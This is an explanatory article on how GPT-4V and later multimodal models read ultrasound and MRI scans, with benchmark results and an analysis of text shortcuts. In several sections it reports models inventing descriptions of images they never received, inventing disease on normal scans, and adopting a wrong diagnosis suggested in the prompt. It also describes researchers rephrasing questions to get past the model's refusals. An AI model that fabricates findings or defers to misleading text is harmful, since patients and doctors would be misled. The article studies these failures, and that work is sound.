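# GPT-4V and later multimodal models on ultrasound and MRI: what they see, what they miss and when they decline to diagnose

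## What is GPT-4V, and what does reading a scan involve?

GPT-4V ("GPT-4 with vision") is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Such systems are called multimodal large language models. OpenAI released GPT-4V to the public in September 2023, and within weeks researchers were testing whether this general-purpose chatbot could read X-rays, ultrasound images and MRI scans.

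In a typical test, a radiologist picks one image from a patient's MRI examination, saves it as an ordinary picture file, uploads it to ChatGPT and types, "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024), in *Revolution or risk?*, put that question to GPT-4V with images from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. The model may name a disease. It may also hedge, which means weakening its answer, for example with a long list of possibilities, or refuse to give a diagnosis, usually with the explanation that it is not a medical professional. The team used scripted follow-ups. If the model gave a long list, they replied, "Please choose only one diagnosis that you think fits best." If it refused, they repeated the question, and if that failed they added that it served an educational purpose. They eventually got a definite diagnosis for every image.

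A disclaimer is a statement that the model is not a doctor or cannot give medical advice. It is different from a refusal because it can come with or without a full answer.

### How a picture gets into a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a long list of numbers. For the model to process a picture, developers have to convert it into the same kind of lists. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method. An encoder condenses the picture into a sequence of numerical summaries, a projector converts those into the language model's format, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the question.

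Google has published how its open model Gemma 3 processes images. The software resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder produces one list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. An averaging step then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. This leaves 256 image tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels, and the language model predicts its reply piece by piece from those tokens and the text. The reply does not have to be based on the picture, because the wording of the question and what the model learned in training about which diseases are common also influence the prediction.

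OpenAI has not published the corresponding steps for GPT-4V, but its price rules give a partial view, and a thread on its developer forum, *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, reproduces them. In high-detail mode the service shrank a large picture to fit within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, shrank it again until the shortest side measured 768, and counted the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover what was left. Each tile cost 170 tokens and every picture another 85. A scan of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels therefore became 768 × 768, took four tiles and cost 4 × 170 + 85 = 765 tokens. In low-detail mode any picture cost 85 tokens, whatever its size. (These are billing units, and only a rough guide to how much of the picture got through.)

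Resizing removes detail before the model processes the image. Under those rules, a 2,048 × 2,048 image lost about 86% of its pixels, and a spot 8 pixels wide shrank to 3. Newer models keep much more detail. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, GPT-6 Astra divides an image into 32-pixel patches and by default keeps its original dimensions up to a limit of 30,000 patches, so the same image stays at full size and takes 4,096 patches. The gain depends on the image's size, though. Huppertz and colleagues saved each image at 512 × 512 pixels, which is one tile under the old rules and 256 patches under the new ones.

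According to the guide, the model also does not process file names or metadata. The metadata in a hospital's scan file includes the kind of scan, the position of the slice and which way the patient lay, and the model receives none of this unless someone types it into the question.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company first trained it to predict the next token in a document, on public and licensed data, and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the replies people prefer. OpenAI withheld the rest, including the model's size, the computing power behind it and the way it assembled the data, and gave competition and safety as its reasons. In OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) the company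 adds that GPT-4V went through the same training, on text and images from the internet and from licensed sources, and that this training ended in 2022. (Javan, Kim and Mostaghni (2024), in *GPT-4 Vision*, give 2021, but OpenAI's own date is the safer one.)

*MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) lists the image encoder among the parts of GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o that OpenAI has not disclosed. Later models are no better documented. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes their documentation as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. So outsiders do not know how many medical scans were in GPT-4V's training data, or whether they included the images that researchers later used to test it.

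Google's MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 adapted for medicine. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) lists its medical training data, which included 47,622 single MRI slices and 59,979 single CT slices, each with report text, but no dataset devoted to ultrasound. The developers left out whole three-dimensional scans. They also retrained the image encoder on more than 33 million medical images with accompanying text so that it would better distinguish subtle differences, but about 32.6 million of those images were small patches of microscope slides.

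### How ultrasound and MRI make pictures

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound, at frequencies far above human hearing, into the body and picks up the echoes from boundaries between tissues. NIBIB's *Ultrasound* (2022), a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, explains that the scanner calculates the depth of each boundary from the speed of sound and the time the echo took, then builds a two-dimensional picture from many such distances. Strong echoes appear bright, while clear fluid returns almost no echo and appears black. Air and bone largely block the view, so the operator spreads gel on the skin to keep air out from under the probe. Higher frequencies give a sharper picture but do not reach as deep.

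Ultrasound images are grainy because many small irregularities in the tissue scatter the sound. The scattered waves interfere with one another to produce speckle, a fine texture that hides anatomy, according to *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, a study of heart ultrasound. The image also depends heavily on the person holding the probe, who chooses the angle and when to freeze the frame. CT, MRI and X-ray give fairly standard views of a whole region, whereas ultrasound has a narrow field of view and suffers from shadows and varying protocols, according to *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026). The operator can also watch the moving picture and tilt the probe to settle a doubt, which a model given one frozen frame cannot do.

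MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves, and no X-rays. The body is full of protons, mostly in water and fat. NIST's *How Does an MRI Machine Work?*, a short explainer from the US standards institute, says that these protons respond to the magnetic field and radio pulses by releasing signals, which a computer converts into images. Each image shows a slice of the body. A brain examination produces a stack of parallel slices, and the scanner usually records the stack several times with different settings. Each set of settings is called a sequence and brings out a different property of the tissue.

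The appearance of an MRI image depends largely on timing. After a radio pulse, the protons realign with the magnet at a rate described by a time constant, T1, while their combined signal fades at a rate described by another, T2. Both vary from tissue to tissue. According to Oncology Medical Physics' *MRI Design and Operation*, the interval between pulses controls how strongly T1 affects the image, and the delay before the scanner records the echo controls how strongly T2 does. On T1-weighted images fat is bright and water dark, which suits the study of anatomy. On T2-weighted images water is bright, so the many diseases that make tissue swell with water tend to show up as bright areas. FLAIR, a variant, suppresses the signal from free fluid so that a lesion next to the brain's fluid spaces stands out. Diffusion images show how easily water molecules move through tissue. In a fresh stroke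 the cells swell and water moves less freely, so the area appears bright.

A full MRI exam can therefore contain hundreds of images, and a radiologist compares the same spot across sequences. Tests of GPT-4V commonly used only a key image, the single picture or slice that an expert picked because it shows the abnormality best. By choosing that image, the expert had already done a large part of the diagnostic work.

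### The steps of a reading

Reading a scan involves identifying the type of scan and the part of the body it shows, deciding whether anything is abnormal, locating any abnormality, and determining what disease explains it. *U2-BENCH* (Noble, Souquet and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 7,241 ultrasound cases, scores several of these steps as separate tasks, including view recognition, lesion localisation and diagnosis.

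An early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. When Huppertz and colleagues showed GPT-4V a CT image of a healthy 30-year-old woman without any background information, the model took it for an X-ray of a foot and diagnosed a bunion. Later steps can also fail when the early ones succeed. Javan and colleagues found the model good at naming the type of scan, but it missed a broken bone in a foot until they drew an arrow to the spot. On a chest CT, it noticed a hazy patch in one lung but reported it in both.

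Left and right are easy to confuse on a scan because, by convention, it shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the picture is the patient's left. Medical testers working with OpenAI found GPT-4V making this mistake, which was one of the errors that led the company to judge the model unfit for any medical function.

Diagnoses also differ in how much of the image they rely on. A gross finding is a large or high-contrast feature, such as a big mass or an implanted device. On ultrasound, a large fluid-filled cyst in the liver is a gross finding that appears as a round black area in grey tissue. On MRI, a plum-sized tumour that pushes the brain to one side is also a gross finding. A subtle indicator is a small, faint or context-dependent sign that is critical to the diagnosis. On ultrasound, a few bright specks in a thyroid nodule, each a millimetre or less across, can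 change the assessment from probably harmless to suspected cancer. On MRI, a stroke a few hours old may show only as a small bright patch on the diffusion images, while the T1 and T2 images of the same slice look normal.

### How researchers score the replies

Many of the published scores come from questions like those in a textbook or board exam, which have a known answer, are often multiple choice, and come with a selected image. Much of this testing is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no training for the particular task and no worked examples in the prompt. For example, the prompt in *MedGemma vs GPT-4* was little more than the name of a disease and the classes to choose from.

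An omission is an abnormality in the image that the model does not report, and a hallucinated finding is one it reports that isn't there. Huppertz and colleagues distinguished hallucinated findings that were at least possible, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, from impossible ones, such as a broken wrist on a chest X-ray.

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the model calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal scans that it calls normal. Omissions lower sensitivity, and hallucinated findings lower specificity. If a model flags 30 of 40 scans with a tumour and clears 54 of 60 scans without one, its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 90%. Neither number is very informative alone, because a model that calls every scan abnormal has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

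When a model refuses some questions, its reported accuracy depends on whether those refusals are counted. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20 and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its coverage is 80%. Its accuracy is 60% on answered questions but 48% on all questions, so two research teams could report different figures for the same behaviour.

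### From GPT-4V to the models of December 2026

OpenAI gave a few partners early access to GPT-4V in March 2023, published its system card on 25 September and opened the feature to paying ChatGPT subscribers by October. Developers accessed it under the name gpt-4-vision-preview. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced that model's retirement on 6 June 2024, accepted no new users after 17 June and shut it down on 6 December, recommending GPT-4o as the replacement. GPT-4 itself stayed in ChatGPT until 30 April 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*.

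Nobody can now rerun the GPT-4V experiments because OpenAI has shut the model down, and their results became outdated quickly even before that. Huppertz and colleagues finished their readings in January 2024 and published them that October, seven weeks before the shutdown. Comparative studies often include models from other companies, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The dates below for OpenAI's models come mainly from its *Model Release Notes* and the November 2026 version of its retirement list.

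| Date | Model | What happened to it, or what was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-4V | Withdrawn 6 December 2024 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Left ChatGPT in February 2026; developers lose access on 14 January 2027 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | First of OpenAI's models built to reason at length before replying |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest chat model at the time |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning models with stronger performance on images; o3 closes to developers on 11 December 2026 |
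| May 2025 | MedGemma | Google's open medical model; the technical report followed in July |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closes to developers on 11 December 2026 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Combined reasoning, coding and work with software tools |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 | Recommended replacements for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 |

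## What does a textbook-style question with an image measure?

A model can answer an exam-style question correctly by reading the image, but it can also work from the patient's history, rule out unlikely options or remember the question from its training data. Its score is the same in each case. To find out how much the answers depend on the image, researchers have asked the same questions with the image removed, with a different image, or with a misleading history.

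### Question formats and the clues they contain

In a multiple-choice question, the model receives a key image, usually some text about the patient, and a list of answers. Several of the studies below use the Image Challenge, an online quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each case has an image, a question such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and five options, and many add a few lines about the patient. Most of the images are not scans. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) could sort 764 cases by type, of which 311 showed skin and 219 were radiology images. Other questions come from radiologists' exams, such as the US in-training exam used in *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology* (2024).

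With five options, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and one that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 60%. The options also help a model that knows a lot of medicine but reads images badly, because it only has to pick the disease that best fits the history.

An open question has no list of answers, so the model must name the disease itself. In *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*, Busch, Han and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on the same 207 teaching cases, with 1,312 images, from the Radiological Society of North America. They gave GPT-4V the history and images and asked for a diagnosis and two alternatives. Its first choice was right in 27% of cases, and it scored 64% on the collection's own multiple-choice questions about these cases. GPT-4 without images scored 18% on the open questions and 47% on the multiple-choice ones.

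Switching from the open format to multiple choice therefore added 37 points for GPT-4V and 29 for GPT-4, while the images added 9 points in the open format and 17 in multiple choice. Both comparisons are imperfect because the multiple-choice questions may have been easier for reasons other than the options, and only GPT-4V had a prompt that led it through the diagnosis step by step.

Writing a report is closer to a radiologist's daily work than answering a textbook-style question, because the model has to describe the images and reach a conclusion without being given candidate diseases. In *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (2023), GPT-4V always wrote its reports to a fixed template. On a mammogram it filled in every heading, though most had nothing worth noting, and the content was not always correct. With some sets of images it described each picture in turn without drawing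 an overall conclusion.

A report can be right on most lines and still miss a tumour, so graders need to compare individual findings. RadGraph F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the findings in a model's report overlap with those in the radiologist's. On chest X-ray reports, GPT-4V scored 0.084, GPT-5 scored 0.140, and MedVERSA, a model built for medical images, scored 0.273.

The choice of images also helps the model. Busch and colleagues point out that the pictures in their collection highlight particular abnormalities. Some newer tests leave more of the work to the model. For example, *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around diagnosis from several images.

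The picture can contain written clues. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, models averaged only 1.7 out of 4 on CT and MRI slices. Some seemed to guess from the words "low back pain" in the prompt and from spinal-level labels left on the images. The test had only five questions, so it illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how common it is.

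The questions may also have been in a model's training data, since the Image Challenge cases go back to 2005. Buckley and colleagues checked for this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Vision's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ended in April 2023. This version of GPT-4V, released by OpenAI in November 2023, correctly answered 89% of the 35 cases published after that date and 79% of 273 cases from the preceding five years. If memorization explained the score, accuracy should have been higher on the older cases. But 35 cases is a small sample, and newer cases come with more text, which makes them easier for the model, so memorization could still have had a small effect.

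### An example that the history answers

An invented question describes a 31-year-old woman who has had numb legs for ten days and feels an electric shock down her back when she bends her neck. A year ago she lost most of the sight in one eye over a few days, and the eye hurt when she moved it. Her sight recovered within two months. The question shows one FLAIR slice from an MRI scan of her brain and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The options are multiple sclerosis, glioblastoma, brain abscess, stroke and meningioma.

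A medical student could answer this question without looking at the image. In multiple sclerosis the immune system damages the insulation of nerve fibres, typically in separate attacks on different parts of the nervous system. Painful loss of sight in one eye is a common first attack, and a shock-like feeling when bending the neck suggests damage to the spinal cord there. The other options fit badly. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, gets steadily worse. A stroke starts suddenly, an abscess usually causes headache and often fever, and a meningioma grows slowly. The slice would probably show bright oval patches next to the brain's fluid spaces, but these would only confirm the diagnosis that the text already made likely.

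A correct answer here is weak evidence that the model read the image. Suppose a model that reads the image well chooses multiple sclerosis 95% of the time, and a model that ignores the image chooses it 90% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, one correct answer raises the probability that the model read the image from 50% to only 51%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90).

If the history is removed and the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", with the same image and options, the accuracy of the model that ignores the image drops to the guessing rate of 20%. A correct answer then raises the probability that a model read the image to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

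Some real questions give the answer away in a similar way. One Image Challenge case shows a rash under ultraviolet light. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V chose the right answer, erythrasma, without the picture, because it was the skin infection among the options that doctors identify with an ultraviolet lamp. The model gave the wrong answer for a picture of a sunken breastbone, which 79% of the quiz's human participants diagnosed correctly.

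### Removing the images

Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, compared the model with and without images on the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination, which doctors can take only after at least five years of training. The team used questions with images from the 2021 and 2023 exams. No official answers are public, so three or more board-certified radiologists discussed each question, and the team dropped those they could not agree on. It also dropped two questions whose images OpenAI's system had rejected as possibly unsafe. Of the remaining 139 questions, which had 290 images, 65 included CT, 51 MRI and 30 nuclear medicine. About 90% asked for one correct option out of five, and the others asked for two.

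In January 2024 the team gave the text and images to GPT-4 Turbo with Vision and the text alone to GPT-4 Turbo. Both prompts told the model to choose an answer even if it was unsure, and the team resubmitted a question whenever a model refused. The model with images got 62 questions right (45%) and the model without them got 57 (41%).

Both models were right on 46 questions and wrong on 66. On the other 27, the model with images was right 16 times and the text-only model 11 times, a split that chance could easily produce (P = 0.44). The text-only model got 82 questions wrong, so there was plenty of room for images to improve the score. The model with images got 16 of those right, about what random guessing among five options would give.

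Two radiologists also graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Their median grades for the text-only model were 5 and 4, and both gave the model with images a median of 3. The model with images mistook bright areas for dark ones and put lesions on the wrong side. The grades somewhat favour the text-only model, because the radiologists judged each reply by the information the model had received, and a model without images cannot misread one. The radiologists also knew which model had written each reply.

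One question showed two MRI images from a 12-year-old girl with headaches and nausea and asked which of five syndromes she had. The answer was von Hippel-Lindau disease, which can cause tumours rich in blood vessels. Both models got it wrong. The text-only model inferred tuberous sclerosis from her history, and the two radiologists scored its reasoning 5 and 3. The model with images misdescribed the scans, and both radiologists gave it a 1.

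An earlier test on Japan's general medical licensing exam had a similar result. According to *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, which included detailed histories. Adding the images did not improve its accuracy.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training by Assessing GPT-4 and GPT-4o* tested both models on 104 questions with images from the Japan Surgical Board Examination, once with the images and once without. It groups the ultrasound and MRI questions separately. The table shows how many answers were correct.

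| Questions | GPT-4 with images | GPT-4 without | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound (13) | 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| MRI (8) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| CT (60) | 25 | 27 | 39 | 37 |
| All questions with images (104) | 47 | 46 | 70 | 64 |

GPT-4 did worse on the ultrasound questions with the images than without them, and better on the MRI questions, but a change of two or three answers in such small groups means little. GPT-4o answered 12 of 13 ultrasound questions correctly with the images, but it got 10 right without them, so its high score is weak evidence that it reads ultrasound well.

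Images helped more in other tests. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (2025) reports tests run in October 2023. On 26 image-based practice questions from the US radiology core exam, GPT-4V got 19 right, and GPT-4 without the images got 7. On 51 image questions from the sample papers of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4V got 44 right and GPT-4 got 33.

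The same team also tested GPT-4V on 150 questions from a commercial question bank, each with a hint written by experts. The hints typically described the image in words, and the team checked that none of them disclosed the answer. GPT-4V got 95 questions right without the hints and 129 with them. In most of the cases where the hint helped, the model presumably had the medical knowledge it needed but had failed to recognize the finding in the image. Its explanations support this, since it misread the image in 42 of the 55 questions it got wrong without hints.

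Buckley and colleagues' results help explain why these studies disagree. The team tested GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on 945 Image Challenge cases in three versions and counted refusals as wrong. The model scored 37% with only the image, 48% with only the text and 63% with both. The quiz's human participants, who had both, averaged 49%.

The researchers then sorted the cases by text length. When the text was only a request for a diagnosis, the model was as accurate with the image alone as with both image and text, and less accurate than the humans. When the text was long and informative, the model was as accurate without the image as with it. Its accuracy rose with the length of the text, while the humans' accuracy did not. Whether an image appears to help therefore depends heavily on how much information the text already contains. The choice of cases can also change the score. Another team had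 reported 88.7% for GPT-4 on the 348 most recent Image Challenge cases, and Buckley and colleagues attribute much of the gap from their own 63% to the longer text in recent cases.

Doctors depend more on the images than the models do. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, physicians got about 40% of the cases right from the text alone and nearly 79% with the images. GPT-4o rose from about 71% to 85%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 from roughly 60% to 67%.

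### Newer models without images

Newer models score much higher on these questions. In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high got 94% of 200 cases right when given both the image and the text. But Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the researchers removed the images.

Stress tests from September 2025 compared models' accuracy with and without images on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and 743 from NEJM. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. The researchers then selected NEJM questions that they judged impossible to answer without the picture. A model without images should score about 20% on these, but GPT-5 and o3 scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5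 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%.

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it usually declined to choose an option when it had no image. Declining was sensible, since none of the models could properly take the test without the images, but the scoring counted it as a wrong answer. The models that guessed therefore scored about ten times higher.

The answer options explain part of the surplus over 20%. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, it fell to exactly 20%, so GPT-5 had evidently been getting clues from the original wrong options. With the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, probably because the picture made the new wrong options easier to exclude. The image clearly mattered, but GPT-5's score on the original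 questions reflected guessing as well as reading the image.

Models can also describe images that are not there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 subject areas without saying so in the prompt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt added instructions that are common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

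The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a brain MRI image that did not exist, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but replies that named a disease outnumbered them. If an upload fails without the user noticing, the reply could contain a detailed diagnosis based on an image the model never received.

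Asadi and colleagues then divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, the average ratio was 70–80%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. Guessing accounts for part of this ratio. On five-option questions, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, a model that scores 60% with images and learns nothing from the text would still have a ratio of 33%. The measured average is still far above what guessing alone would produce on such questions.

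The wording of the control condition also matters. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said there was no image and asked it to guess than when the image was simply missing. The text-only prompt of Hirano and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that it would get no images. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4 Turbo behaves like GPT-5.1, but if it does, their 41% understates what it could score from the text alone, and the images would have added less than the four points they measured.

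### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model's explanation gives another view of how it reached its answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, gave GPT-4V 207 Image Challenge questions published between January 2020 and February 2024. Their prompt asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, in separate sections. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, first from memory and then with reference material. They also checked each section of GPT-4V's reply against the journal's official explanation.

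GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right. The physicians got 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score. With reference material, they got 95.2%. A senior medical student got 61.4%. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians had missed from memory.

But about 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%) contained an error in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was wrong most often, in 27.2% of the correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the medical knowledge. In one case the model counted three CT images when there were two. In another it correctly diagnosed a severe form of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, pictured from different angles, came from the same disease.

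The model described the image before it chose an option, so a wrong description followed by a right answer suggests that the answer came at least partly from elsewhere, most likely the history or the options. This is not proof, because some errors were minor and a model can use a feature of an image that its description leaves out.

The 35.5% figure is uncertain. Only one physician judged each question in the main analysis. When extra physicians checked the 34 general internal medicine cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate. Across specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The less accurate physicians may therefore have missed some errors, which would make the true share higher.

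### Misleading text and swapped images

When the history and the image support the same diagnosis, a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Buckley and colleagues therefore added text that contradicted the image. They took the 348 cases that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision had answered correctly from the image alone and added an invented colleague's suggestion of a wrong option. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested option in 68% of cases. An invented patient history that suggested the wrong disease reduced accuracy to 6.8%.

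The starting score of 100% overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers kept only the cases it had answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, and the model could answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so its score would have fallen below 100% on a repeat even without misleading text. That cannot account for most of the drop, since the model's errors were overwhelmingly the option that the text had suggested. The model did sometimes resist, as when it rejected the colleague's suggestion and correctly identified a picture of Becker's naevus, a brown and often hairy patch of skin.

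Radiologists also read the history, and Buckley and colleagues cite a case in which an earlier written interpretation led physicians to repeatedly overlook a spinal cord abnormality on MRI. An image that contradicts the text should still prompt a second look, but Buckley and colleagues report that the model was more likely to reinterpret the image to fit the suggested disease.

In the stress tests of September 2025, the researchers instead kept the text and replaced the original image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 got 83.3% right with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3 from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

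The researchers took the drop as a sign that the models had memorised links between particular pictures and answers. Another possible explanation is that the question's text still fitted the old answer, so a model that weighed both the text and the image had a reason to keep that answer. Either way, GPT-5 followed the new image in about half the cases, which a model that ignored images could not have done.

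### How far text shortcuts can go

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays. They started from a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray question set, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, including descriptions of X-rays it had never received.

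The model probably did not memorise the questions, because Qwen 2.5 came out a year before ReXVQA and the later training did not include the test questions. It had learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. Its score is a poor guide to the other models' abilities, since they did not have the same training, but it shows that a text-only system can beat radiologists on this test. A high score on ReXVQA therefore does not prove that a model can read an X-ray.

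The most direct way to check whether a model uses the image is to alter the image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers covered the part of the X-ray relevant to the question, which should lower the accuracy of a model that uses the image. Text-only models were nearly as accurate as multimodal ones, but the only models that reached the level of radiologists were ones that did use the image.

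## How well do the models read ultrasound images?

GPT-4V could almost never tell what was wrong from ordinary hospital ultrasound images when it was given no patient history or answer options. The main evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* (Brin, Sorin and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model on 230 emergency room images, 74 of them ultrasound, from Sheba Medical Center in Israel in the first week of October 2023.

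### GPT-4V on emergency images

The researchers deliberately made the test easy. An attending radiologist and a second-year resident picked cases that a first-year resident would typically diagnose, and kept only those with a confident, unambiguous report from a senior radiologist. That report served as the correct answer. The two dropped borderline cases, such as a possible bowel obstruction or a poor-quality chest X-ray of a patient lying down. Just under half of the images (111) were normal. The ultrasound images showed kidneys (46), testicles (18) and the right upper quadrant of the abdomen (10), which contains the liver and gallbladder. The abnormal ultrasound images included kidneys swollen with urine, kidney stones, gallstones and testicular masses.

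The team sent every image through OpenAI's API with the same prompt. The prompt began with a sentence explaining that the study was testing GPT-4's image recognition in healthcare. The team then asked the model to "Identify the condition and describe key findings in the image" and to give the type of scan, the body part, and the disease, or "normal" if there was none. The two radiologists compared each reply with the findings. The counts below leave out images on which the model gave no answer, and this raises its scores slightly.

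| | X-ray | CT | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan correct | 52 of 52 | 101 of 101 | 68 of 68 |
| Body part correct | 52 of 52 | 98 of 101 | 39 of 64 |
| Disease, or "normal", correct | 34 of 51 (67%) | 36 of 99 (36%) | 6 of 66 (9%) |
| *Abnormal images* | 29 | 53 | 29 |
| Correct disease | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Called normal | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong disease | 5 | 24 | 11 |
| Wrong body part | 0 | 0 | 12 |
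| *Normal images* | 22 | 46 | 37 |
| Called normal | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Disease invented | 5 | 27 | 29 |

Answering "normal" every time would have scored 43% on the X-rays, 46% on the CT images and 56% on the ultrasound images. GPT-4V did better than that only on the X-rays, where ten of its 34 correct answers contained a mistake about the finding's location or meaning. Its perfect score for identifying the body part on X-rays is also less impressive because every X-ray in the set showed a chest.

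GPT-4V often failed to identify the organ in an ultrasound image, and recognised a testicle in only 1 of 15. The published percentages for disease work out at 2 correct answers on 43 kidney images and 1 on 13 testicular images, which leaves 3 correct among the ten images of the right upper quadrant. Ten images are too few to show that GPT-4V was better at reading livers and gallbladders.

### Inventing disease is different from missing it

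GPT-4V named the right disease in 5 of 29 abnormal ultrasound images and recognized 1 of 37 normal images as normal. That is a specificity of 3% and, if the model has to name the right disease, a sensitivity of 17%. But sensitivity usually measures only whether a model calls an abnormal scan abnormal. GPT-4V called one abnormal image normal, named the wrong disease in 11 and got the body part wrong in 12. The paper prints one of those 12, a swollen kidney that the model took for a pelvis with gallstones. If the other 11 replies with the wrong body part also named some disease, the model flagged 28 of the 29 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 97%.

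But GPT-4V also flagged at least 29 of the 37 normal images as abnormal. Brin and colleagues do not explain its seven other wrong replies on normal images. Even if it had called all seven normal and only got the body part wrong, its specificity would have been 22%. It came close to calling every scan abnormal, which would be useless.

Missing disease and flagging healthy patients cause different problems for a doctor who has to act on a model's reply. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease. A cautious model that finds three of the ten and wrongly flags two healthy patients misses most of the disease, but three of its five warnings are right. A model that flags all ten and, like GPT-4V, also flags 29 of every 37 healthy patients will flag about 81 people, of whom 10 are ill. A flagged patient then has about a 12% chance of having the disease, when the doctor already knew the chance was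 10%. If doctors relied on the first model's "normal" results, ill patients would go without treatment. The second model would send most healthy patients for further tests, and some of them would be told they might have a testicular tumour.

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-4V to invent abnormalities, since "Identify the condition" implies that there is one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model called 17 of 22 normal chest X-rays normal with the same prompt.

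### Newer general models

The closest recent counterpart to the Israeli test is *From Anatomy to Pathology* (Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues uploaded 92 still images from ultrasound textbooks, 58 of them abnormal, each in a new chat. Two raters graded the replies on the view, the anatomy and the disease, and a third expert settled disagreements. Given only the image, the model was fully correct about disease in 33 cases (36%), one fewer than if it had always answered "normal".

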